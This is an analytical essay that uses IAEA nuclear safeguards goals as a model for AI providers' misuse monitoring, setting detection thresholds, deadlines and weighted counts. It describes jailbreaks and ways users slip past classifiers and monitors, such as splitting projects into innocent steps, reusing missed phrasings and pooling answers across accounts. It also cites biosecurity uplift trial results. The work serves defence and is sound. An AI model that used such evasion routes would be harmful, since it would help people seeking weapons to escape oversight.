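# IAEA detection probability and timeliness goals as a precedent for detecting AI misuse

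## What nuclear safeguards promise and why they are compared with AI misuse safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. The accounting, inspection and monitoring measures it uses for these checks are called safeguards. More than 180 countries have safeguards agreements with the agency, according to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021). Most of these agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty requires every member state except the five recognised nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons and open its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA checks.

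The IAEA chooses an amount of nuclear material, a deadline for detecting its removal and a probability of detection, and plans its inspections around them. It does not promise to catch every government that removes material from peaceful use. Companies that offer AI models to the public face a similar problem. A few of their users may want help with a weapon, the companies' defences sometimes fail, and it is unclear what a company can honestly promise about the users who get past them. The IAEA has used numerical answers to its own version of this question since 1977.

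### The objective

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, is the template for NPT safeguards agreements. Its paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as "timely detection" if a state diverts "significant quantities" of its nuclear material to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown", and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Diversion here means removing declared material from peaceful use.

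IAEA safeguards do not promise to detect small losses or to prevent diversion. The NPT refers to preventing diversion, but according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, safeguards can do this only to the extent that the risk of timely detection deters a government. The IAEA has no enforcement power of its own. Its Board of Governors can report a violation to the UN Security Council, and other states then decide how to respond.

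The phrase "purposes unknown" means that inspectors who find material missing do not have to prove that it went into a bomb, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington. If the state cannot give a reasonable explanation and a weapons purpose is plausible, the agency should report the case. An AI company looking at a suspicious account is in a similar position, since it will seldom learn what the person meant to do.

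Most of the time, inspectors have no violation to detect. In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) put assurance first among the purposes of safeguards, because a state that passes inspection shows its neighbours that it is keeping its word, which removes one of their reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

### SAGSI's four numbers

INFCIRC/153 does not define "timely" or "significant" and gives no figure for the "risk" of detection. Inspectors need numbers to decide how many containers to open and how soon to return. In 1975 the IAEA's Director General set up the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), and one of its first tasks was to turn these terms into quantities. John Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, describes it in *SAGSI* as a body of originally ten and later 17 experts, nominated by governments but serving as individuals, who can only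 advise. Its reports go to the Director General and IAEA staff, not to member states, so outsiders know its reasoning mostly at second hand.

The American physicist Thomas Cochran gives one such account in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). He writes that SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and found four terms in the objective, some only implicit, that needed numerical values. SAGSI submitted these values to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards in 1977. The table lists the four terms beside the corresponding questions that an AI provider would have to answer.

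| Term in the objective | SAGSI's parameter | Nuclear question | AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant quantities" | Significant quantity | How much missing material must the checks be able to reveal? | How much dangerous help must the monitoring be able to reveal? |
| "Timely detection" | Detection time | How long may pass between a diversion and its discovery? | How long may pass between the help and its discovery? |
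| "Risk of early detection" | Detection probability | If a state has diverted material, how likely are the checks to reveal it? | If someone is pursuing a weapon through the service, how likely is the provider to notice? |
| Implicit | False alarm probability | If nothing is wrong, how often will a check signal a violation anyway? | How many innocent users will the monitoring flag? |

The quantity is roughly one bomb's worth of material, or 8 kg for plutonium. The detection times are based on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components, from days to about a year. The IAEA's 1983 booklet gives an aim of 90–95% detection and less than 5% false alarms. In statistical notation, the chance of a false alarm is α and the chance of missing a violation is β, so the detection probability is 1 − β and the IAEA was aiming for a β of 5–10%. Writers often attribute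 these percentages to SAGSI, probably correctly, since the group proposed values for all four parameters. But the booklet presents them simply as the IAEA's aim and credits SAGSI by name with the conversion and detection times.

The numbers were not very binding. Cochran writes that SAGSI was careful to describe them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the agency accepted them as such. The IAEA also described the goals as "not rigid requirements". From each general goal, the agency derived a separate inspection goal for each plant, which took into account how accurately the material there could be measured and what it was reasonable to ask of the operator. The agency later defined the terms in its safeguards glossary, and the IAEA (2022) still notes in the current edition that the glossary has no legal status. Even so, the 1983 booklet's figure of 8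 kg of plutonium still appears in NTI's 2020 table.

The IAEA acknowledges in its booklet that no one can derive parameters such as the 90–95% detection probability from physics or engineering, because choosing them involves policy. A company therefore cannot rely on science alone to set the right detection probability. The IAEA also acknowledges that the percentage covered only the checking of material accounts, the part of its work for which it could calculate a probability. It had no method for calculating the overall chance of detection at a plant where it also relied on cameras and seals, as it did at nearly every plant, so the figure did not estimate the chance of catching a cheating government.

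### How inspectors check

Safeguards begin with paperwork from the state, which keeps a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, declares to the IAEA what it has and where, and fills in a questionnaire on the design of each facility. Inspectors confirm the design on site. For accounting purposes, each facility has one or more "material balance areas", and the operator keeps books for each area as a warehouse does for its stock.

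Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. The books then show 120 kg. The operator stops the process, cleans out the equipment and measures what is there, and the answer comes to 118 kg. The missing 2 kg is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Measurement error can produce a MUF of 2 kg even if nobody has taken any material. In 1983 the IAEA put measurement uncertainty at about 1% of the material measured. For a plant that handles a tonne of plutonium a year, that is about 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

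Since a state that diverts material could also falsify its books, inspectors take their own measurements. They count and weigh items, use radiation detectors to check the contents of containers without opening them, and send samples to laboratories. Measuring everything would take too much effort, so they pick items at random and measure enough of them to reach the detection probability they want. Between visits they rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras. In the early 1980s, the cameras over spent fuel ponds took pictures on film at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months, which was often enough to meet the timeliness goal for spent fuel.

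Inspectors work at facilities they don't control, partly on the state's terms. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency needs the state's consent for each inspector, and it must avoid hampering the country's economic development or interfering unduly in the operation of its plants. Routine inspections are limited to agreed points within a facility. A special inspection can include places the state has not declared, but only after the agency consults the state.

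Inspectors look for anomalies that might indicate diversion, such as a material balance that does not close or a dummy fuel assembly in place of a real one. The IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities in 1982, and it reported that each year's checks turned up numerous inconsistencies, usually caused by printing errors, measurement errors or broken instruments. It had resolved all of them after investigation, and in twenty years of safeguards it had never concluded that a state had diverted material.

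Despite that clean record, Iraq had been running an extensive secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, after the First Gulf War. According to the Belfer Center paper, the agency had concentrated on declared material because it believed that any hidden programme would have links to the declared one and would show up there, but Iraq's had no obvious links. A 95% chance of noticing a gap in the declared accounts does not help detect a programme that uses no declared material.

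### What an AI provider does

The AI counterpart is a provider's misuse safeguards, the measures it uses to stop or detect users who seek harmful help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described the main safeguards and the weaknesses of each in a brief on biological misuse.

Developers can apply some safeguards before they release a model. They can filter dangerous material out of its training data, but vaccine research uses the same biology, and the model may piece together what was removed from harmless sources. They can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak, an input that gets an AI system to give help it should withhold, can still draw that knowledge out. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for nearly any request.

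Once the model is in use, classifiers (usually smaller AI models) score requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They also block legitimate scientists, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users may get past them by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. Abuse monitoring addresses that weakness by tracking an account over weeks or months and looking for a pattern that no single request would reveal. It is hard to define that pattern without flagging honest researchers or intruding on everyone's privacy. Identity checks tie an account to a person, which may deter some people and makes bans more effective, but the checks fail against someone using a stolen identity.

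Developers address these weaknesses by combining the layers. The Forum declines to say which combination works best, explaining that measuring how well safeguards withstand new kinds of attack is still a research problem.

Refusals and blocking classifiers either stop a request or fail to. Monitoring is closer to what the IAEA does, because it is used to catch misuse that the other safeguards missed, and its value depends on how soon the provider notices and what the provider does next. The nuclear precedent is therefore much more useful for monitoring than for refusals.

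### Promising detection instead of perfection

An AI provider that promised zero jailbreaks would break its promise the first time someone found one. It could instead promise to detect campaigns, where a campaign is the whole series of requests that one person or group makes to AI systems in pursuit of a weapon. Following the IAEA's form, the provider would promise that if someone obtained at least a set amount of help towards a weapon from its service, it would notice with at least a set probability and within a set number of days, while wrongly flagging no more than a set share of its other users. The question is whether a provider that can't promise zero jailbreaks can honestly promise this.

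There is a simple argument that monitoring can detect a misuse campaign even when it misses most of the harmful requests that get past the refusals. If each such request has an independent 5% chance of being flagged and a campaign needs 50 of them, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The requests are unlikely to be independent, because a user who finds a way of asking that the monitor misses will keep using it. In the extreme case, where the monitor either catches all 50 requests or misses all 50, the chance of detection falls back to 5%. Real campaigns presumably lie somewhere between 5% and the figure for independent requests, and the case for borrowing from the IAEA depends heavily on where they fall in that range.

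A numerical detection goal would also need a framework around it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the nuclear safeguards system into three parts: the state's undertakings, the objectives and the means of attaining them, and the resulting findings. For an AI provider, the equivalents would be terms of use, a detection goal and monitoring designed to meet it, and a published finding on whether the provider had met the goal.

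The two cases differ first in who is being monitored. The IAEA deals with known governments that have signed agreements and have a lot to lose. It expected a formal finding of violation to bring at least public humiliation, and probably reactions from other states. An AI provider deals with a very large number of people it doesn't know, some of whom would lose only an account and could open another. The booklet distinguishes international safeguards from the national systems that protect nuclear material against thieves and terrorists. Those national systems may treat a much smaller amount of material as significant, and the agency thought similar inspections would be politically unacceptable between states. In this respect, detecting AI misuse looks more like the task of those national systems than that of the IAEA.

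The second difference is that the IAEA counts a substance. Governments singled out nuclear material for international control partly because it is easier to account for than explosives, poison gases or bacteria, and because in the early years it was scarce and confined to a few countries. Removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left, so an inventory can reveal the loss. An AI model's answer does not come out of a stock, and the person who receives it can copy it freely, so there is no inventory to check and no equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF). A provider would like to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing serious harm that comes from using the system, but no one has a scale for measuring it.

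The last difference, that a provider inspects its own service, partly favours the provider. IAEA inspectors need a state's consent and see only a sample of the material a few times a year. A provider can run an automated check on every request, and it can slow, refuse or cut off a user within seconds without anyone's consent. But false alarms drive away its customers and a published detection may embarrass it, whereas the IAEA has no commercial stake in the plants it inspects. Like the IAEA in Iraq, a provider can also miss activity outside what it monitors, because a determined person can use a competitor's service or download a model and run it at home.

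## Setting the amount that must be detected

SAGSI's first parameter was the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The quantity is small for plutonium and highly enriched uranium because they can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. It is larger for low enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further because it contains less than 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

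| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium (less than 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

At each plant, inspectors try to check enough to conclude that nobody has diverted at least one significant quantity during the accounting period. This goal covers both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes the whole amount at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. A state that removed 700 g of plutonium every month would pass 8 kg in the twelfth month, and inspectors who looked only for large single losses would miss it. An AI provider will mostly face the protracted kind, because people usually ask for help with a long project in pieces.

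### The dispute over 8 kg

The significant quantity is a planning figure, and "one bomb's worth" is only loose shorthand for it. Unlike a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, it includes an allowance for the material a state would lose while processing it and making parts. It is also not the least material that a bomb could contain. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that people often describe it as that minimum, or as the amount in one Nagasaki-type bomb, and he considers both descriptions wrong.

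The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were not technically defensible and should be about one-eighth as large. Cochran, who reports the NRDC's case, also points to an inconsistency, since one significant quantity of low enriched uranium holds three times as much uranium-235 as one of highly enriched uranium. He calculates that a state could take one significant quantity of low enriched uranium, at just under the 20% limit, and enrich it further into about three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

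The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore attributes the difference to what each body assumes about the adversary.

Moore also explains why the IAEA is unlikely to lower the significant quantity to 4 kg. Inspectors have to visit often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits, so the lower value would require about twice as many visits. The agency is chronically short of money, which makes any change a political matter among its member states. Moore adds that if a state can divert enough for a weapon without exceeding the current values, the system arguably has a gap, and someone should keep re-examining whether the risk is acceptable.

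A lower significant quantity would also make measurement error a bigger problem. At an uncertainty of 1%, the error equals the 8 kg significant quantity when a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the error would equal it at 400 kg a year. More visits alone would not solve this.

The figure of 8 kg therefore reflects what the agency can afford and measure as well as what a bomb requires. An AI provider would face similar pressure. The lower it sets the amount it must detect, the more it has to spend on checking, so it has a reason to prefer estimates that put the danger point high. It could let outsiders judge whether this influenced its choice by publishing the kind of adversary it assumed and what halving the amount would cost.

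### Counting harmful requests

A provider needs a unit before it can choose a number, and the easiest thing to count is the harmful requests that the model has answered. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, relies on such a count in its plan against bioterrorism. They have in mind a small team without top experts that would get stuck working alone. They assume it would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and therefore at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. The plan depends on this assumption because every further request gives the monitors another chance to catch the team.

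Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, says that he is not a biosecurity expert and does not know whether the assumption is right. A footnote describes the alternative, in which the model occasionally gives a really good answer and only 1 to 30 requests would be dangerous. For example, the model might supply a strong high-level idea or work as a much better search engine. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that this would help a bioterrorist much, but they acknowledge that it might be a crux. The estimates range from one request to thousands, a much wider gap than the NRDC's eightfold disagreement with the IAEA.

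The amount also depends on the type of harm, so a provider would need a separate one for each type, much as the IAEA has one for each material. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the essay treats cheaper labour as the main danger from AI in cybercrime. If the aim is to keep the damage below $100 million, it might be enough to keep the number of criminal requests below 100,000, at about $1,000 of damage per request.

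The essay dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, when a user typically asked a question, read the answer and asked another. Newer models can carry out long tasks by themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete on its own. If one instruction can set off a hundred steps of work, a limit of several hundred user messages is far too high, and the provider would have to count the model's actions instead.

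### Counting steps on a pathway

A provider could also set the threshold as a share of the steps in a weapon project. It would list the steps the project needs, record which of them the model has helped an account with, and act once the account passed that share. The IAEA's acquisition path analysis is similar. It examines the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable material.

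Suppose the list has 20 steps and the provider acts once a user has received help with six. A user who asks 200 questions about one step has a count of one, while a user who gets one excellent answer on each of six steps reaches the limit. Counting steps is therefore better than counting requests at catching users who need only a few very good answers.

However, the limit would miss someone with training who can already do 18 of the 20 steps and needs help with only two, even though that person is more dangerous than a novice who reaches it. Many of the steps are also ordinary laboratory work, so honest researchers would ask for help with them too. A provider could give extra weight to the steps where people usually get stuck, but it would first have to know which steps those are.

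### What trials of uplift have found

A provider ultimately wants to limit uplift. Researchers can estimate uplift on harmless tasks by giving AI to a random half of the participants in a controlled trial and comparing how the two halves perform.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had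 used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. People with AI tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The results are consistent with a moderate benefit, but make a very large average benefit for novices with those models unlikely.

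Results for computer-based tasks are quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a virology test on which novices did about equally well with and without AI. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, the same answer can help one person a lot but not help someone who already has the source, which makes it hard to assign a fixed amount of uplift to an answer.

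In the laboratory trial, participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the 39 sessions, and about 95% of them still did not complete the core tasks. Several hundred requests were therefore usually not enough for a novice with a mid-2025 model. This fits the assumption in the Redwood Research essay, though it is weak evidence about skilled people. Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful than lighter ones at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. The estimate was imprecise, but it does not support the idea that each extra request adds a fixed amount of help.

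These results are probably already out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' AI transcripts and laboratory notebooks. On one task, the trial had recorded 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. Among those who started the hands-on work with a sound plan, the success rate may have been as high as 41%. The low overall rate was therefore partly due to bad advice as well as a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on laboratory inexperience to keep people from causing harm.

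A provider that had used the 2025 trial to set its limit at 900 requests would probably have to lower it for newer models, and would need another trial to learn by how much. One of the people behind the trial writes, in an article published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year, but cautions that this one covered only novices and that trials may understate AI's real effect because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. An AI provider would have to revise its limit with almost every major release, whereas the IAEA has kept the same value for plutonium for decades.

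Even a perfect measure of laboratory uplift would not directly give the increase in risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the connection. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

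The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% on the assumption that a repeat of the trial would find that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it. These forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of a disaster. That is the closest thing available to an estimate of how uplift translates into harm, but I would not base a threshold on it, because individual estimates varied enormously and most of the group had overestimated how much AI would help in the original trial.

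Developers currently describe their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These levels help the company decide which safeguards a model needs, but they cannot serve as a significant quantity because they describe what the model could do, not how much it has already helped a particular user.

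### Information leaves no gap in the accounts

An obvious objection is that advice is not a material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, because people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. The article mainly argues against an international agency to control the spread of AI, which is a different proposal from monitoring the users of one service, but the difference between knowledge and material matters for both.

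Because people can copy answers, they can pool them. If the limit is 100 harmful answers per account, five people who get 40 each all stay below it but have 200 between them. The provider therefore has to set its limit per campaign rather than per account, and try to work out which accounts belong together.

A provider has no inventory to check, so it also cannot count on a later shortfall to reveal an answer its monitors missed. Nobody can take back what a person has learned, even though a state can put diverted plutonium back under safeguards. Both are reasons to set the amount well below the total help a weapon project would need.

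Despite this objection, a provider does have something to count. When a model runs on the provider's own computers, every request and answer passes through its systems, so it can keep a complete record of what went out. As far as its privacy rules allow, it can also search old records again after it learns of a new jailbreak, whereas inspectors cannot go back and measure last year's plutonium.

Providers already use this visibility. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The case shows that a provider can recognise such use and act on it, but it does not show what share the provider catches. None of this applies to models that people run on their own machines.

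AI Frontiers also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. I think this point is harder to answer. The help a model gives also increases by degrees. A bomb with too little material does not work, so a limit on material has some basis in physics. Partial advice can still help, and a person can often fill the gaps from a library, so any limit on advice is somewhat arbitrary. Inspectors have found the nuclear limit useful even though the dispute over 8 kg shows that it is less sharp than it looks. But a provider should not present its own limit as the point at which danger begins.

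### A weighted count

The IAEA gives nuclear materials different values. A kilogram of uranium-235 counts as 1/25 of a significant quantity in highly enriched uranium but only 1/75 in low enriched uranium, because low enriched uranium is further from use in a weapon. An AI provider could weight its model's answers in the same way, since a plain count treats them all alike.

The table shows a simple version with a limit of 100 points per campaign. The weights are invented for illustration and apply only to answers on subjects that matter for a weapon.

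| What the answer does | Points | Answers needed to reach 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what standard textbooks contain | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Solves a specific problem in the user's project | 1 | 100 |
| Replaces the judgement of a rare expert | 10 | 10 |

With these weights, a campaign of 100 ordinary troubleshooting answers reaches the limit, fewer than the "at least hundreds" that Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume. Ten expert-level answers also reach it, so the scheme covers part of their 1-to-30 scenario. No scheme that adds up requests can cover a single decisive answer, so a provider has to rely on refusing or blocking that request.

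The provider would need to test the weights on ordinary users. Someone who asked 900 textbook questions on these subjects, about as many prompts as a typical participant in the laboratory trial sent, would collect 90 points and come close to the limit through ordinary study. The provider might reduce the lowest weight to 0.01, or to zero unless something else about the account suggested a weapon. It would also have to check how consistently its classifiers and staff assigned points, since grading errors would distort the total just as errors in weighing plutonium distort a material balance.

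Halving the limit would affect a provider differently from the IAEA. A provider that already scores every request would have no more requests to score, but more innocent accounts would exceed the limit and need review. Suppose 1,000 innocent accounts a month exceed a limit of 100 points. A limit of 50 would flag 2,000 if the number of accounts is inversely proportional to the limit, or 4,000 if it is inversely proportional to the square of the limit. The provider can find out which estimate is closer by testing several limits on its past records before choosing one.

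AI providers can therefore set an amount in advance, as the IAEA does, but it will not stay valid for as long as the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium. A provider should state which type of harm, kind of user and model its figure applies to, and review the figure whenever a new model can give more help in fewer answers.

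## Setting how soon it must be detected

A state that has removed a significant quantity of nuclear material still has to make it into weapon parts, and the IAEA wants to discover the removal before the state finishes. SAGSI's second parameter, detection time, therefore started from conversion time, the estimated time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon.

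When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes that the state already has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material to the plant and assemble the device, so a real project would take somewhat longer.

The agency used conversion times to set its timeliness goals, the targets for how quickly it should be able to detect a diversion. The goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary, which Cochran quotes.

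| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the last three rows, the goal equals or slightly exceeds the longest conversion time. For metal, the goal is three to four times as long as the conversion time.

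These goals determine how often inspectors visit. They apply only to abrupt diversion, because inspectors look for protracted diversion when they close the accounts for the whole period.

### Which goals are still in use

In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, which set a deadline for the agency. It wanted this deadline to roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 glossary defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, such as the time from the diversion to the end of the path, so the term now describes how long the state would need.

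The difference matters when a path has several steps. Suppose a state takes spent fuel, spends two months extracting the plutonium, and then spends one month turning it into metal. The agency has three months to detect the removal of the fuel, but only one month to detect the conversion to metal once it begins.

The conversion times are still in the 2022 edition, but the goals of one month, three months and one year are not. The IAEA now ties conversion times to the Safeguards Criteria, rules from 1988–1995 that fixed the type and frequency of checks for each kind of facility. In a report to its Board, the IAEA (2014) acknowledged that inspectors using the Criteria had concentrated more on completing the listed checks than on what the checks were for. It planned instead to set objectives for each state based on its nuclear industry and technical abilities. Under this approach, a target can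 specify the probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period, but the IAEA keeps the details in internal documents.

In practice, however, the IAEA kept its 1970s timeliness goals for 40 years with one change, Larrimore writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*. In states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities, the agency extended the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, because it assumed it would probably notice secret preparations to extract the plutonium. Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped write the Criteria, adds that the agency still uses them in some states, including those with older agreements that cover only specified items.

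Iran provides recent examples of two of the goals. Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025) reports that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes a June inspection of the Bushehr power reactor as part of the agency's "regular quarterly verification activity". A three-month interval fits the original goal for irradiated fuel.

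Setting a timeliness goal does not guarantee that inspectors can meet it. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% weighed 440.9 kg before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Liechtenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press that inspectors still could not verify this stock in November 2026. By then, they had missed the monthly verification goal for 17 months.

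Outsiders also cannot easily tell how often the agency meets its goals elsewhere. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that the IAEA still required minimum timeliness goals under its newer approach but no longer published the results in its annual safeguards report (FDD, 2017). An AI provider that sets a deadline should publish how often it meets that deadline.

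### The timely-warning criticism

Cochran accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for metal. He calculates that in 1945 Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb, and he sees no reason why a prepared state would need longer today. He is puzzled that the timeliness goal for the same material is one month. If inspectors visit every 30 days and a state removes the metal just after a visit, it could have finished components about three weeks before they return.

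Cochran also argues that a month is too short for a response. Even if inspectors discover the loss immediately, IAEA staff have to write a report, the Board of Governors has to consider it and refer it to the UN Security Council, and governments then have to put pressure on the state. None of this is likely to happen within ten days, so shortening the goal would not solve the problem. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in these forms. He also recommends setting the goals at the lower end of each conversion time range.

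He also objects to the longer conversion times. A state with a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel could take plutonium already separated there, which shortens the conversion time from months to weeks. A small hidden enrichment plant could reduce the time for low enriched uranium to weeks or months. The right deadline therefore depends on the state's facilities as well as the material it takes.

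Larrimore comes closest to giving the officials' side, although he does not answer Cochran directly. He thinks inspectors should aim to give the Board "early warning" so that governments have time to act. When the agency extended the goal for spent fuel, it reasoned that a state has to prepare before it diverts anything and that inspectors may notice the preparations. One could defend the one-month goal the same way, since conversion takes only 7–10 days if a state has already built and tested everything else.

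This defence depends on the agency's ability to find hidden preparations, which it failed to do in Iraq before 1991. Since then it has gained satellite images, environmental samples and wider access in many states. But a secret programme has no known starting date from which to measure a deadline. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* describes targets for how often the agency carries out particular analyses and visits. Larrimore asks on what basis the agency could choose that frequency, and leaves the question open.

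Cost and politics also help explain why the goals are not shorter. Larrimore recalls that states with large nuclear programmes felt the agency was inspecting them too much. Cochran notes that inspections were less frequent than even the existing goals required, because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

Critics still make the same argument. In slides on the agency's guidelines, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a US research group, compares the conversion time for metal with the one-month goal and concludes that timely detection "is not possible" (NPEC, 2025). In *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, Victor Gilinsky and his co-author propose separating what the agency can safeguard from what it can only monitor. Safeguarding means detecting a possible diversion early enough for others to intervene, while monitoring means learning about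 it afterwards. An AI provider could usefully make the same distinction for each type of harm.

### Two clocks for an AI provider

An AI provider has to track two time limits for detecting misuse. The first applies to a single campaign and runs from when the model first gives the user substantial help until the user no longer needs it. The second applies to a new jailbreak and runs from when somebody finds it until its use by many people has raised the overall risk above the level the provider accepts.

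The provider should try to notice a campaign before the user has collected enough help. Suppose the limit is 100 points, as in the weighted count described earlier, and monitoring alerts staff when an account reaches 50. A user who gains two points a day will reach the limit 25 days later, so a review that takes two weeks is fast enough. If the user instead gains 20 points a day, staff have two and a half days.

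A provider should also assume, as the IAEA does, that the user has everything else ready. Some users will have equipment, materials and partial knowledge before they open an account, and the provider will rarely know who they are. A deadline based on a typical beginner will be too late for users who need only the last missing step from the model.

How soon a provider must detect a jailbreak depends on how many people are trying to cause harm and how quickly a working method reaches them. A jailbreak posted on a public forum can spread within hours, but the provider's staff can read the forum too. If the finder keeps it private, it will help fewer people but may stay hidden for much longer. A provider therefore cannot rely on reports of public jailbreaks to protect against a single careful user.

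### The three-month simulation

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) simulates a hypothetical developer that gives itself one month to correct a dangerous deployment after identifying the problem. The developer can improve its safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the model. The simulation tests whether a month is short enough if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless.

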